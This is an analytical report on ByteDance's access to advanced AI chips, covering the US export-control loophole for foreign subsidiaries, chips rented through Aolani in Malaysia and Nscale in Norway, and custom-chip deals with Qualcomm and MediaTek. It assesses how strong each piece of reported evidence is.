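The only public estimate of how many chips went through this gap comes from one anonymous person. Freifeld and Potkin reported for Reuters on 31 May that the number was unclear, but that a chip industry source with deep knowledge of the supply chain put it in the hundreds of thousands. They did not say how the source arrived at that number, which companies bought the chips or which models they bought.

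Press coverage soon made the estimate look better supported than it was. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy* (2026) put it in the headline and attributed it to a source who had spoken to the South China Morning Post. The newspaper had probably carried the Reuters report, in which case this person was also Reuters's source. McGuire's statement that Chinese companies had bought the chips "very likely at scale" was his own judgement, and he gave no count.

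There is some circumstantial evidence. Orders from Southeast Asia had surged over the previous year, according to *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), a brief by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute. Tom's Hardware suggested that the gap could explain a 366% rise in AI chip shipments to Malaysia. But many other companies were building data centres there, and some rent to Chinese customers, so a rise in shipments does not show who owned the chips.

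Nvidia denied that any of this had happened. A spokesperson called the loophole a "social media story" and said the company's partners had always acted as though it did not exist. Nvidia has an interest in saying so, but when Hawkins wrote about the dispute several days after the Reuters report, it was still unclear whether any such sales had taken place.

If the estimate is right, this route was far bigger than the licensed one. If 200,000 of the chips were B200s, their combined TPP would be about 7.2 billion, nearly five times that of all the H200s Nvidia could have sold to China for $2.4 billion in the quarter to October. The estimate comes from one unnamed source, and it needs better support given how much capacity it implies.

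### Chips already in data centres

BIS said that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require "bona fide operators" of data centres who otherwise follow the export rules to stop using, storing, servicing or disposing of chips they already had. Without this assurance, an operator might have broken another part of the regulations, General Prohibition Ten, which forbids knowingly dealing in illegally exported items.

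BIS did not define "bona fide operator", and Baker McKenzie thought the term could cover several kinds of company in the data-centre business. The assurance applies only to chips that have already arrived. It does not permit new deliveries or protect the company that sold the chips. BIS ended the guidance by pointing readers to its procedure for voluntarily reporting violations, so it evidently thought some sellers might have broken the rules.

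McGuire took the passage on data centres as an admission that shipments had been taking place. FDD also read the guidance as a sign of illicit sales. The suspicion is reasonable, but the agency might have written the same thing as a precaution, without knowing whether there had been any sales.

### Reactions in Washington and Beijing

John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, praised BIS for closing the loophole. Democratic senators Warren and Kim were much less satisfied. In *Warren and Kim Statement on Trump Administration Failure to Close AI Chip*, they wrote that the administration's failure to update its rules may have inadvertently let the most advanced American chips reach Chinese companies. They called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify and said his department could still close the loophole by issuing "clear and comprehensive guidance",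 so they evidently did not think it had done so the day before.

By July, Elizabeth Warren had accepted that the guidance closed this loophole, but she complained that BIS had left another open in its checks on foundries that make chips for Chinese front companies. In a letter to Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), she asked for every letter and advisory opinion since May 2025 that told a company whether it needed a licence to sell to firms with a Chinese parent. These documents could show whether BIS had ever confirmed the first loophole in writing.

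FDD wanted BIS to start taking away Chinese companies' access to chips they had obtained unlawfully, and Congress to investigate how many such chips there were. It also claimed "clear evidence" that companies tied to China's military had gained computing power through the gap. It cited a New York Times report on the Chinese military's attempts to buy Nvidia chips, but the report does not show that the military got any through foreign subsidiaries.

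China's commerce ministry objected on 4 June. Its spokesperson, He Yongqian, said the US was using national security as a pretext and seriously harming Chinese companies' legitimate rights, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). The ministry also referred to "so-called" regulatory loopholes, according to Caixin's *Business Brief (June 5)* (2026).

Trade lawyers focused mainly on what their clients had to do. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026) traced the uncertainty to the announcement of May 2025. In November, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) still described the law since that announcement as unclear.

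### What this means for ByteDance

None of the accounts of the loophole contains evidence that ByteDance bought covered chips through a foreign subsidiary, though it had the money and a need for chips outside China. Freifeld and Potkin named no Chinese buyer. Hawkins mentioned Alibaba as the kind of company that might have been able to buy the chips, and McGuire used a Tencent subsidiary as a hypothetical example.

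ByteDance could also use the chips remotely without buying them. If it rents computing time from a company such as Aolani, the operator of the Malaysian cluster reported in March, only Aolani receives the chips. ByteDance receives nothing that the parent-company rule covers, as long as the operator has no Chinese parent and keeps control of the machines.

BIS has described the gap in much the same way. When it announced the November rule, BIS (2026) said it was bringing controls on remote access further into line with those on physical shipments. In the rule itself, it called the new requirement a "logical extension" of the parent-company rule.

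The guidance of 31 May still left some room for argument, because it refers to chips "for" companies with a Chinese parent as well as exports "to" them. A data centre built for one Chinese tenant might arguably hold chips that are "for" that tenant, even if another company owns them. Morrison Foerster called BIS's November claims about the legality of earlier remote-access arrangements "contestable".

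## Renting Nvidia chips in data centres outside China

ByteDance's largest reported rental of AI chips is in Malaysia, where a small cloud company called Aolani planned to install about 36,000 Nvidia B200s for it. The Wall Street Journal reported the plan on 12 March 2026, citing people familiar with it. US rules allowed the arrangement at the time because Aolani would own the chips. Aolani had probably installed only part of the cluster by November, when the rules changed and its banks paused a loan for the project.

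### How the chips get from Nvidia to ByteDance

Aolani is a "neocloud", a company that buys AI chips and rents out computing time on them. It gets its servers from Aivres, which builds them around Nvidia's chips, according to two summaries of the Wall Street Journal's report: Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* and The Standard's *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips, WSJ reports*.

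| Step | Owner of the chips afterwards | Licence needed in March 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia sells chips to Aivres | Aivres | Not for delivery in the US; elsewhere it depends on Aivres's parent |
| Aivres sells servers to Aolani | Aolani | No, if Aolani has no parent in China |
| Aolani installs the servers in Malaysia | Aolani | No |
| ByteDance pays to use them | Aolani | No, except for certain military uses |

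The first sale raises the hardest legal question because Aivres has links to Inspur, a Chinese technology group on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which names companies that need a licence for American technology. *Nscale Must Ask Washington for a Licence to Keep Renting Nvidia GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) cited Financial Times reporting that Aivres and another server maker, Kaytus, are Inspur subsidiaries. The department listed Inspur over allegations that it had supplied the Chinese military. Aivres itself is not on the list. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed one, but two months later it suspended the change for a year, so it did not affect Aivres in March 2026.

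Aivres is based in California, and a sale within the US is not an export. Nvidia could therefore deliver chips to Aivres there without a licence, even if Inspur is its ultimate parent. If Aivres took delivery at a factory in Asia, the parent-company rule could apply.

Aivres could then ship the servers to Aolani without a licence as long as Aolani had no parent in China. The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* reports that investors including K3 Ventures, a Singapore venture-capital firm, set up Aolani in late 2023 with a holding company in the Cayman Islands. It names no other investors. A Chinese investor with a small stake would not have triggered the parent-company rule.

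Renting the chips to ByteDance generally needed no licence either. Aolani told the Journal that its customers do not own the chips or have any claim on them. BIS had warned in May 2025 that an operator could still need a licence if it knew that a Chinese customer was training models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Tom's Hardware noted that ByteDance was on neither the Entity List nor the US list of military end users.

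Nvidia defended the arrangement, saying that the export rules are designed to let companies build and run clouds outside the restricted countries, and that this business would bring tens of billions of dollars to the US. It also said that it reviews all its cloud partners before they can receive its products, either directly or through a server maker. Aolani said it "adheres fully to all applicable export control regulations", and told Reuters that it aimed to serve multiple companies in Asia and elsewhere. ByteDance did not immediately respond to Reuters.

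According to the subheading of the Tom's Hardware article, BIS was also "on board", but the article quotes only Nvidia. If the deal needed no licence, BIS would have had no application to approve.

### The cost of the cluster

The 500 systems are racks called GB200 NVL72, according to Tom's Hardware. Each rack holds 72 B200 chips, together with ordinary processors, networking equipment and liquid cooling, so 500 racks hold 36,000 chips. At $2.5 billion, a rack costs $5 million, and the cost per chip is:

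$2.5 billion ÷ 36,000 ≈ $69,400

This figure includes each chip's share of the other equipment in the rack. It is a minimum because the Journal put the total at more than $2.5 billion.

Aolani was running about $100 million worth of hardware in March, at least part of it older equipment. It had been renting servers with Nvidia's H100 chips to ByteDance in Malaysia since February 2025. The new cluster would cost about 25 times as much as the hardware Aolani was running in March. At the new cluster's price per rack, $100 million would buy 20 racks, or 1,440 chips.

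Aolani needed a great deal of outside money. Initial payments had reportedly gone through by March, but Tom's Hardware wrote that it was not completely clear who was funding the expansion. The source of the money could also affect the legal position. Customers often pay for computing time in advance without becoming owners of the machines. But if ByteDance financed the machines and had exclusive use of them for most of their working life, it would have many of the benefits of owning them. BIS might then have argued that the chips were "for" ByteDance under the May 2026 guidance. Aolani's statement that its customers have no claim on the chips would count against that argument.

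### How much Aolani has installed

The best figures come from Aolani's announcements, which do not break the chips down by customer. On 21 September, Aolani (2026) announced that it would work with Nvidia to deploy 22,000 more GPUs in Malaysia and the Philippines in early 2027, bringing its total to more than 48,000. That leaves about 26,000 GPUs that Aolani had already installed or planned to install before then.

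Aolani's total of 26,000 chips is 10,000 fewer than the cluster in the Journal's report, and ByteDance cannot have had all 26,000 if Aolani was also serving other customers. Earlier in September, Aolani (2026) had announced a deal to supply FriendliAI, a San Francisco company that runs AI models for other businesses. The total probably also includes the H100s. So unless Aolani left part of the ByteDance cluster out of its total, it had not finished the cluster by September.

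The additional 22,000 GPUs would not close the gap in the way the Journal described. According to YCO Cloud (2026), Aolani's partner in the Philippines, they are Blackwell Ultra chips, a later model than the B200, and more than 10,000 of them are for that country, which leaves fewer than 12,000 for Malaysia. YCO Cloud described the Philippine site as serving local government, businesses and start-ups as well as foreign AI companies.

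Electricity does not seem to have been the main obstacle. A GB200 rack uses about 120 kilowatts, so 500 racks need about 60 megawatts before cooling and other losses. Aolani had committed to about 80 megawatts in Malaysia for 2026, according to Xinhua's *Singapore firm plans for up to 500MW AI data center capacity* (2026). That would be roughly enough for the whole cluster. In October Aolani signed letters of intent for another 500 megawatts, starting in the second half of 2027, but parties to such letters can usually withdraw.

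Within days of the announcement of the new US rule on 16 November, banks paused a $480 million loan to buy Nvidia chips that ByteDance would use remotely, according to The Business Times' *Banks pause US$480 million chip loan tied to China’s ByteDance* (2026). A week later, the Chinese financial site CFi.CN's *美AI芯片新规重挫亚洲数据中心融资 数百亿贷款骤停* (2026) identified the borrower of a loan of that size as Aolani and said the banks were asking it further questions. At $69,400 a chip, the loan would pay for about 6,900 chips, or just under a fifth of the planned cluster.

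On 26 November the Financial Times reported that ByteDance might abandon the deal, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia suspends server shipments to 4 countries, FT says* (2026). Three people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that Nvidia had instructed its manufacturing partners to stop sending servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Dell and Supermicro had already told buyers there that their orders would not ship. Nvidia declined to comment, and ByteDance and Aolani did not respond. It was unclear whether the halt was temporary, but while it lasted Aolani would have struggled to finish the cluster even with the loan.

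### Chips that ByteDance rents in other countries

ByteDance can get computing capacity abroad by building its own data centre, putting its own servers in leased data-centre space, or renting another company's servers. The parent-company rule restricts the chips ByteDance buys but not those it rents, so the most powerful chips it is known to use abroad belong to other companies.

| Country | Nvidia chips | Operator | Evidence |
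|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | H100s; 36,000 B200s planned | Aolani | Anonymous sources and company statements |
| Indonesia | More than 7,000 B200s under discussion | Not named | Anonymous sources |
| Norway | 2,304 B200s | Nscale | Loan agreement in a US regulatory filing, and press reports |
| Iceland | Number not disclosed | Nscale | Press reports |
| United States | Number not disclosed | Oracle | Two anonymous sources |

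The Journal reported that ByteDance was in talks to use a cluster of more than 7,000 B200s at an Indonesian data centre, about a fifth the size of the Malaysian cluster. Tom's Hardware said ByteDance was considering the plan, so these reports don't establish that the capacity exists.

The evidence that ByteDance rents Nvidia chips is firmer for Norway than for Malaysia, although the Norwegian cluster is much smaller. Nscale, a London company, filed a $105 million loan agreement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission as part of its planned stock-market listing. The loan finances 2,304 B200s at Nscale's data centre in Glomfjord, Norway, and the agreement names a cloud services contract with Spring, a Singapore company. Dina (2026), in *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO*, points out that neither the agreement nor the prospectus mentions ByteDance, but the Financial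 Times identified Spring as a ByteDance subsidiary.

Spring accounted for $24 million of Nscale's $33 million revenue in 2025. Nscale's revenue rose to $140.6 million in the first half of 2026. Its largest customer, which the prospectus does not name, provided 52% of that, or about $73 million. If that customer was still ByteDance, it was spending far more than the year before. According to Faisal, Nscale expected its largest customer's share to fall below 20% for 2026 as bigger contracts with Microsoft and Anthropic began.

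ByteDance may therefore be using more than the 2,304 chips in the loan agreement. It also leases capacity in Iceland, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026). The roughly $3 billion covers Nscale's agreements with Tencent, ByteDance and other Chinese companies, and EconoTimes does not give ByteDance's share. Part of the total is for about 6,000 newer Nvidia chips that Tencent plans to use in Indonesia.

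The Glomfjord site has the same kind of supply chain as the Malaysian one. The Financial Times identified Aivres and Kaytus as suppliers. The lender, Macquarie, required Nscale to monitor how Spring used the chips and to report suspicious configurations. This gives the lender some protection, but Nscale can check that the chips are still in Norway much more easily than it can tell what a customer's program is doing on them.

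ByteDance rented Nvidia's best chips from Oracle in the United States, according to two people with knowledge of the arrangement cited in The Information's *China's Nvidia Loophole*. The chips never left the US, so they were not exported. The Information reported that Alibaba and Tencent had discussed getting chips for data centres they would run themselves in the US.

### Data centres for TikTok

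Other ByteDance projects abroad involve much more money but are weaker evidence of its access to advanced AI chips. A video service needs huge numbers of ordinary processors and disks to store and deliver videos, which category 3A090 does not cover. TikTok also uses AI to recommend and moderate videos, so the two kinds of work can share a building, but investment in a TikTok data centre is not evidence that it contains covered chips.

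ByteDance set aside $350 million for data centres in the southern Malaysian state of Johor, according to *Malaysia's Data Center Boom*, which cites an earlier Wall Street Journal report. In June 2024, Malaysia's trade minister said the company would spend a similar amount, 1.5 billion ringgit, on expanding its Johor facilities. He also said it planned to invest about 10 billion ringgit ($2.1 billion) to make Malaysia a regional AI centre. He was speaking nearly two years before the Aolani report, and these amounts cannot be added to Aolani's $2.5 billion to get a total for ByteDance's chip purchases.

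ByteDance also relies on data-centre developers. CFi.CN called DayOne, a Singapore developer with data centres in Johor, ByteDance's largest data-centre supplier. A company like DayOne typically provides the building, electricity and cooling, and the tenant or a cloud company brings the servers. Adding DayOne's capacity to Aolani's could therefore count some capacity twice, because a neocloud's chips may be in a developer's building.

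The official announcements for Finland, Thailand and Brazil are about TikTok:

- **Finland:** In April 2025 TikTok announced a €1 billion data centre as part of Project Clover, its programme for storing European users' data in Europe. It uses leased data-centre space in Norway for the same programme, separately from Nscale's chips in Glomfjord.
- **Thailand:** The country's Board of Investment approved a $3.8 billion TikTok project in early 2025 and classed it as data hosting.
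- **Brazil:** In December 2025 TikTok announced an investment of more than 200 billion reais, about $38 billion, in a data centre in the state of Ceará. The Brazilian developer Omnia is its partner for the building, and Casa dos Ventos is to supply wind power.

These announcements give investment totals, which can cover many years of equipment and construction, but not the number of AI chips. The parent-company rule would apply to any B200s that TikTok bought for these sites. The November rule added a licence requirement for Thailand and Brazil based on the country itself, as it did for Malaysia, Indonesia and Singapore.

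### The practical limits of renting abroad

Training data has to be stored near the chips. Text is fairly easy to move, but a video model such as ByteDance's Seedance may need petabytes of data (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Sending one petabyte over a dedicated link takes about nine days at 10 gigabits a second, or about 22 hours at 100 gigabits a second. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that engineers from a Chinese AI company had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives because transferring the data online would have been slow.

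Having to use data centres abroad is mostly an inconvenience for a company as large as ByteDance. *Malaysia’s Data Center Boom* argues that processing data for AI costs so much more than transmitting it that sending the data a long way makes sense. Chinese law may be a bigger obstacle, because a company needs a government security review before sending "important data" or the personal information of more than a million people abroad. ByteDance could avoid much of this restriction by training on data from its international apps, which it already keeps outside China.

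Bringing a finished model back is quicker. A model with 10 trillion parameters, the size ByteDance was reportedly training in August, takes up about 10 terabytes at 8 bits per parameter. A 10-gigabit link could carry that in a little over two hours. W.Media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026) suggests that Chinese companies can train models in Southeast Asia and later run them in China on locally made chips, such as Huawei's. The Journal described the Aolani cluster's purpose more narrowly, as supporting research and development outside China and meeting growing demand from ByteDance's customers worldwide. ByteDance has AI teams in Singapore, San Jose and Seattle that could use it.

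Johor has land, water, and electricity that comes mostly from coal, and it is next to Singapore, which has run short of room for large data centres. But GB200 racks usually require a new building or an expensive conversion, even where an empty data hall has enough electricity, because they need liquid cooling and much heavier electrical equipment. Each uses about twelve times as much power as an ordinary server rack, which uses perhaps 10 kilowatts and can be cooled by air.

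Renting leaves ByteDance exposed to the finances of much smaller companies. In April 2025, Nscale was less than a year old and trying to raise about $2.7 billion on the basis of a pending ByteDance partnership, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startup Nscale Chases ByteDance Deal and $1.8 Billion in Debt* (2025). Aolani's lenders were also relying on rent from ByteDance. If a lender loses confidence in ByteDance or in the legality of the rental, the operator may be unable to buy the chips.

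Lenders lost confidence in November. Four loans worth $7.8 billion, to data-centre companies serving ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, ran into delays, extra reviews or a shortage of lenders, although nobody had reported a cancellation by 25 November (Faisal, 2026, *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans*). The largest, for $6.6 billion, was to Bridge Data Centres, which the American investment firm Bain Capital owns. Citigroup and JPMorgan added terms on US chip controls to a loan to Bridge (Dina, 2026, *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan*).

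Manoj Purush, a lawyer at Reed Smith in Singapore, told Reuters that banks may now want to see a US licence before they let a borrower draw money for chips. He added that an operator could lose a major customer and still have to pay for construction, reserved electricity and interest (AsiaOne, *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny*, 2026). Nscale faces this risk with chips that are already running. Macquarie can demand early repayment of $332 million in loans if the new controls end Nscale's work for ByteDance (CFi.CN, *美AI芯片管制升级威胁Nscale数十亿融资扩张*, 2026). Nscale says it is confident it could find other customers.

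Nvidia's September agreement with Aolani includes revenue sharing and credit support, which should make the 22,000 additional chips easier to finance. Nvidia has also offered guarantees to other cloud companies, but these do not remove the need for an export licence.

If an operator went bankrupt, a customer would normally try to buy its machines and keep using them, but ByteDance would need a US licence to do that. Without one, it could keep using the machines only if another operator without a Chinese parent bought them and was willing and allowed to keep ByteDance as a customer.

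### Renting and smuggling

The Information reported in late 2025 that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek was training models on thousands of Blackwell chips smuggled into China from data centres in Southeast Asia, according to The Decoder. In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring a permit for moving powerful American chips out of the country.

The best-known dispute concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore neocloud that Alice Huang founded in 2023 and that became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. US officials have investigated whether it helped get chips into China. Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (November 2026) reported that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to her. Having the chips in Shanghai without a licence would be much more serious than a Chinese company using them in Malaysia. But Huang's link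 to the data centre does not by itself show that the chips came from Megaspeed.

Megaspeed has said it complies with US export controls. Nvidia said in 2025 that it had visited several Megaspeed sites, found the chips where they were supposed to be, and had no reason to believe that anyone was diverting them. Both statements came before the report about Shanghai and do not address it. Nvidia's visits could show only that the chips it checked were in place at the time.

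The same kind of check would be useful for Aolani. An inspector could count the racks in Malaysia and match their serial numbers to Nvidia's sales records, which would be good evidence against smuggling. The US government would not learn from this what ByteDance was training on the chips. Officials who object to Chinese companies using the chips at all would still object even if every chip was where Aolani said it was.

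## What Qualcomm agreed to do for ByteDance

Under a deal that Bloomberg reported on 26 May 2026, ByteDance would buy millions of ASICs from Qualcomm to run its AI agent software. Owning these chips would make it less dependent on the companies it rents from. Qualcomm would also help ByteDance get a chip it had already designed ready for production. A month later, Reuters reported that the two companies were still discussing custom chip design. The purchase and the design work are probably separate arrangements, although they may overlap. The evidence for ByteDance's part in both comes from anonymous sources.

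### The May report

Bloomberg learned of the purchase from people familiar with the matter, according to Singh's Reuters summary, *Qualcomm strikes AI chip deal with TikTok owner ByteDance, Bloomberg News reports*. Quartz attributed the production help to "a separate source", so that part of the report may rest on one person's account. Qualcomm declined to comment, ByteDance did not reply, and Reuters could not verify the report. Reuters and Quartz both add that the deal would be lawful only if the chips stay below the US performance limits.

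Qualcomm's shares rose by as much as 8.3% that day. Investors had been waiting for a customer like this because Qualcomm had struggled to find buyers for its AI chips in a market that Nvidia dominates. On 29 April, Qualcomm (2026) had told them only that a custom-chip project with "a leading hyperscaler" was on track. A hyperscaler is a company that runs very large data centres, so the term could have meant ByteDance or one of several American companies.

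It is unclear whether the millions of ASICs and the chip that ByteDance designed are the same product. Quartz wrote that the partnership "extends to" manufacturing services, which suggests that this work is separate from the ASICs. But they could be the same product, given how custom chips are usually made.

### From a finished design to a finished chip

A finished chip design still needs a lot of work before it can be manufactured. It may be only a description in code of what the circuits should do, checked in simulation. Engineers then have to turn the code into a layout that fixes the position of billions of transistors and the wires between them. The layout has to follow the rules of one foundry's production process, so a company that moves a design from Samsung to TSMC has to redo much of this work. Engineers usually also add ready-made blocks from specialist suppliers, such as the circuits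 that send data on and off the chip at high speed.

The design then goes to the foundry, a step called tape-out. The foundry makes a set of masks, the stencils for printing the circuits. A set can cost tens of millions of dollars for the most advanced processes. The first samples arrive some months later. If they have a serious fault, the designer corrects it, pays for new masks and waits again for new samples.

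Once the samples work, somebody has to order wafers, the silicon discs on which the foundry prints many chips at a time. Foundries commit their best production lines well in advance, so a new customer may have to wait. A packaging company cuts each wafer into individual chips, called dies, and mounts them on a base. In AI chips, the dies often sit beside stacks of fast memory. Dies are tested before and after packaging, because an undetected faulty die can waste the memory attached to it.

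Quartz used the phrase "manufacturing services", which could mean anything from checking a layout to delivering tested chips. Qualcomm has decades of experience with this work from its phone chips. In the custom-chip business, the supplier often orders the wafers in its own name and sells the customer the finished product. If Qualcomm does that here, the "Qualcomm chips" ByteDance buys could be chips that ByteDance designed itself, which would make the two parts of the deal a single purchase.

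### The June talks about custom design

On 24 June four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Qualcomm was in talks to provide chip-design services to ByteDance. The details had fewer sources, according to Reuters' *Qualcomm in talks to provide custom chip-design services to ByteDance, sources say*:

- Three people said that Qualcomm would design custom chips for ByteDance.
- Two said the chips would partly use technology from Alphawave Semi, a specialist in high-speed connections between chips.
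- One said the talks covered video processing units, with the aim of starting mass production by the end of the year.

Three of the sources said the talks might not lead to a finished design and that ByteDance might choose other partners. Neither company responded to Reuters. Constantin (2026) wrote in *Qualcomm in talks to design custom chips for ByteDance* that the two sides had signed nothing, which is more definite than anything in the Reuters report.

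A video processing unit compresses video and converts it into the formats that different phones and connections need. ByteDance has to do this for every clip users upload to TikTok and Douyin. Bloomberg reported that the ASICs were for running AI agents, which is a different job, and this is the best reason to think the two reports describe different work. *TikTok owner ByteDance in advanced talks to buy custom AI chips* (Sunil, 2026) also treats the supply deal and the design talks as separate.

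Reuters wrote that ByteDance would become an early customer of Qualcomm's design business if the talks succeeded. That fits less well with the possibility that ByteDance ordered millions of custom chips from Qualcomm in May. Such an order would already have made it an early customer, unless ByteDance had designed the chips itself or Qualcomm had designed them for a wider market.

The timetable is also odd. A new advanced chip normally takes well over a year to go from the start of design to mass production, so one due in mass production by December must have been nearly finished in June. The video processor could therefore be the design that Bloomberg's source called complete. If so, both reports describe the same job but differ on whether the companies had agreed on it.

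The Reuters report does not contradict the purchase itself. Bloomberg reported again in October that ByteDance had reached a deal with Qualcomm earlier in the year for millions of AI chips, according to DoNews' *消息称字节跳动洽谈采购联发科 AI 芯片用于数据中心* (2026), a Chinese summary. Bloomberg was repeating its own report, so this adds little evidence, but it evidently did not think the June talks had overtaken that earlier report.

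Qualcomm also spoke in June of a data-centre chip for China that would comply with US rules. This is consistent with the ByteDance deal but does not confirm it, because Qualcomm could sell such a chip to any Chinese customer, whereas an ASIC is designed for a single customer.

### ByteDance's own processor

The South China Morning Post's report of 29 June described another chip, ByteDance's next central processing unit (CPU). According to Chen, ByteDance wanted to finish designing it by early 2027 at the latest and begin mass production and wider use in the second half of that year. One source said ByteDance had been using an early version since late 2025, and another said tape-out of the new CPU could come sooner because the need was urgent. Qualcomm was helping to speed up development and secure foundry capacity.

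A CPU does the general work of a computer. It handles much of an AI agent's work between calls to the model, but it does not replace the GPU or ASIC that runs the model.

In July, Udinmwen (2026), in *ByteDance is quietly building its own chip to escape Nvidia's grip entirely*, also reported that Qualcomm was helping ByteDance secure foundry capacity, but the article's web address describes the product as an AI accelerator to rival Nvidia. The product was probably the CPU from Chen's report a week earlier. If so, the article is not evidence of another AI chip, or that Qualcomm had booked any capacity for the ASICs.

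### Earlier chips and partners

ByteDance had been looking for help with its own chips for at least two years. In June 2024 Reuters reported that ByteDance was working with Broadcom, the largest American designer of custom AI chips, on a 5-nanometre AI processor that TSMC would make. ByteDance and Broadcom already did business in server and networking equipment, according to Fortune's *TikTok owner ByteDance talks with US tech firm Broadcom* (2024).

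By early 2026 ByteDance was talking to Samsung, which runs a foundry and makes memory chips, about manufacturing ByteDance's own inference chip. ByteDance expected samples by the end of March and planned to produce at least 100,000 chips that year, possibly rising to 350,000, according to Mo, Potkin and Pan's *ByteDance developing AI chip, in manufacturing talks with Samsung, sources say* (2026). The talks also covered memory, according to TechNode's *ByteDance said to be developing AI chip* (2026). For a buyer short of memory, that may have been as attractive as the foundry.

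ByteDance disputed this account, calling reporting on its chip project inaccurate without saying what was wrong, and Samsung declined to comment, according to Particle.news' *ByteDance in Samsung Talks for 'SeedChip' AI Processor as Company Disputes Report*. ByteDance has never publicly disclosed its progress in designing chips, Chen wrote, so its denial cannot be checked against anything it has published.

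| Chip | Reported partner | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| 5-nanometre AI processor | Broadcom, with TSMC as the foundry | In development, June 2024 |
| Inference chip, codenamed SeedChip | Samsung | Manufacturing talks, February 2026 |
| ASICs for AI agents | Qualcomm | Supply deal reached, May 2026 |
| Video processing unit | Qualcomm | Talks, June 2026 |
| New CPU | Qualcomm | Design due by early 2027 |
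| ASICs for data centres | MediaTek | Advanced talks, October 2026 |

The table probably counts some chips twice. SeedChip could well be the finished design in Bloomberg's report, because ByteDance expected samples of it two months earlier. But Qualcomm would have had less to do if Samsung had already made working samples, so the match is most plausible if the Samsung talks had failed or ByteDance wanted a second foundry. The planned volumes also differ greatly, since even 350,000 chips would be less than a fifth of two million, the smallest number that "millions" can mean.

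### The MediaTek talks

In October ByteDance was close to a similar deal with MediaTek, a Taiwanese company also known for phone chips. The talks were advanced, but the companies had not finalised the deal or settled the number of chips, according to TechNode's *ByteDance nears deal to buy MediaTek’s custom AI chips for data centers* (2026), which summarised a Bloomberg report. Reuters could not immediately verify Bloomberg's report, according to Manoj's *ByteDance nears chip supply deal with MediaTek for data centres* (2026). ByteDance could become MediaTek's second-largest ASIC customer, after Google.

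MediaTek needs more large customers to meet its targets. According to Sunil, it expected about $2 billion from AI chips in 2026 and wanted 15% of a market that it estimated at $80 billion in 2027. That share would be worth $12 billion, six times the 2026 figure. *MediaTek's AI bets diverge across markets* (Peddie, 2026) gives $2.5 billion for 2026 and a market share of 10% to 15%. As of 4 December, Peddie still described Google as the centre of the business.

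A MediaTek order would not necessarily replace Qualcomm's. Large buyers often use more than one chip designer, as Google does with Broadcom and MediaTek, to get a better price and some protection if one supplier runs late. Packaging is another reason to add MediaTek, because TSMC's lines for packaging AI chips together with memory are short of capacity and MediaTek can also use Intel's, according to Peddie. But the talks also fit the warning from Reuters' sources in June that ByteDance might go elsewhere for its designs.

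### What Qualcomm's results show

Qualcomm said on its July earnings call that revenue from data-centre chips would begin in December, according to 华尔街见闻's *高通电话会* (2026), a Chinese account of the call. Reuters reported the same date for mass production of the video processor, but the revenue could equally come from another customer's chip.

The November results make this more likely. Qualcomm announced that it would work with Amazon on several generations of AI data-centre products, and it kept its target of $5 billion in data-centre revenue for the fiscal year to September 2027, according to 凤凰网's *高通第四季度营收同比下降8%，汽车业务营收增89%首破20亿美元* (2026). Amazon is a leading hyperscaler, so it may have been the customer that Qualcomm mentioned in April, which the press took to be ByteDance, or Qualcomm may have both companies as customers. The $5 billion target does not show how much revenue Qualcomm expects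 from either.

Qualcomm's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to US regulators, covers the year to 27 September, which ended before data-centre revenue was due to start. Qualcomm lists tensions between the US and China over trade and national security among the subjects of its forward-looking statements, but it also sells many phone chips in China, so it would include this warning even without ByteDance. Shipments to ByteDance could first appear in the results for the quarter to December. Qualcomm published its results for the previous December quarter on 4 February.

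### What each company gains

Qualcomm needs something to replace its phone business. Its revenue from phone chips fell 26% in the quarter to September, according to EconoTimes' *Qualcomm Handset Revenue Falls 26% in Fiscal Fourth Quarter* (2026). High memory prices have made phones more expensive and reduced demand. Qualcomm is also losing Apple as a customer, and expected Apple's orders to fall by about half in the December quarter from the quarter before.

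In July Qualcomm (2026) forecast that its non-phone revenue, including data centres, would grow by more than 60% in fiscal 2027. Its car and connected-device businesses, which make up nearly all of that revenue so far, brought in about $13.1 billion in fiscal 2026. Growth of 60% would add about $7.9 billion, of which $5 billion would come from data centres if Qualcomm met its target for them. Qualcomm can hardly meet the forecast without large data-centre customers, so a buyer of millions of chips would be valuable even at a low profit margin.

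The deal would also help Qualcomm win other customers. A company considering a custom chip wants a supplier that has already delivered one in large numbers. Broadcom and Marvell have done this, but Qualcomm is still new to the business. To catch up, it bought Alphawave for about $2.4 billion, completing the purchase by its February results, according to Qualcomm (2026).

ByteDance would get chips that suit its own software. It knows which models it runs and which calculations they repeat most, so it can leave out features it does not need. The saving over a GPU grows with the number of tokens the chips process. But the design is fixed a year or more before the chip arrives, and if ByteDance's models change a lot in that time, it may have millions of chips that run them badly.

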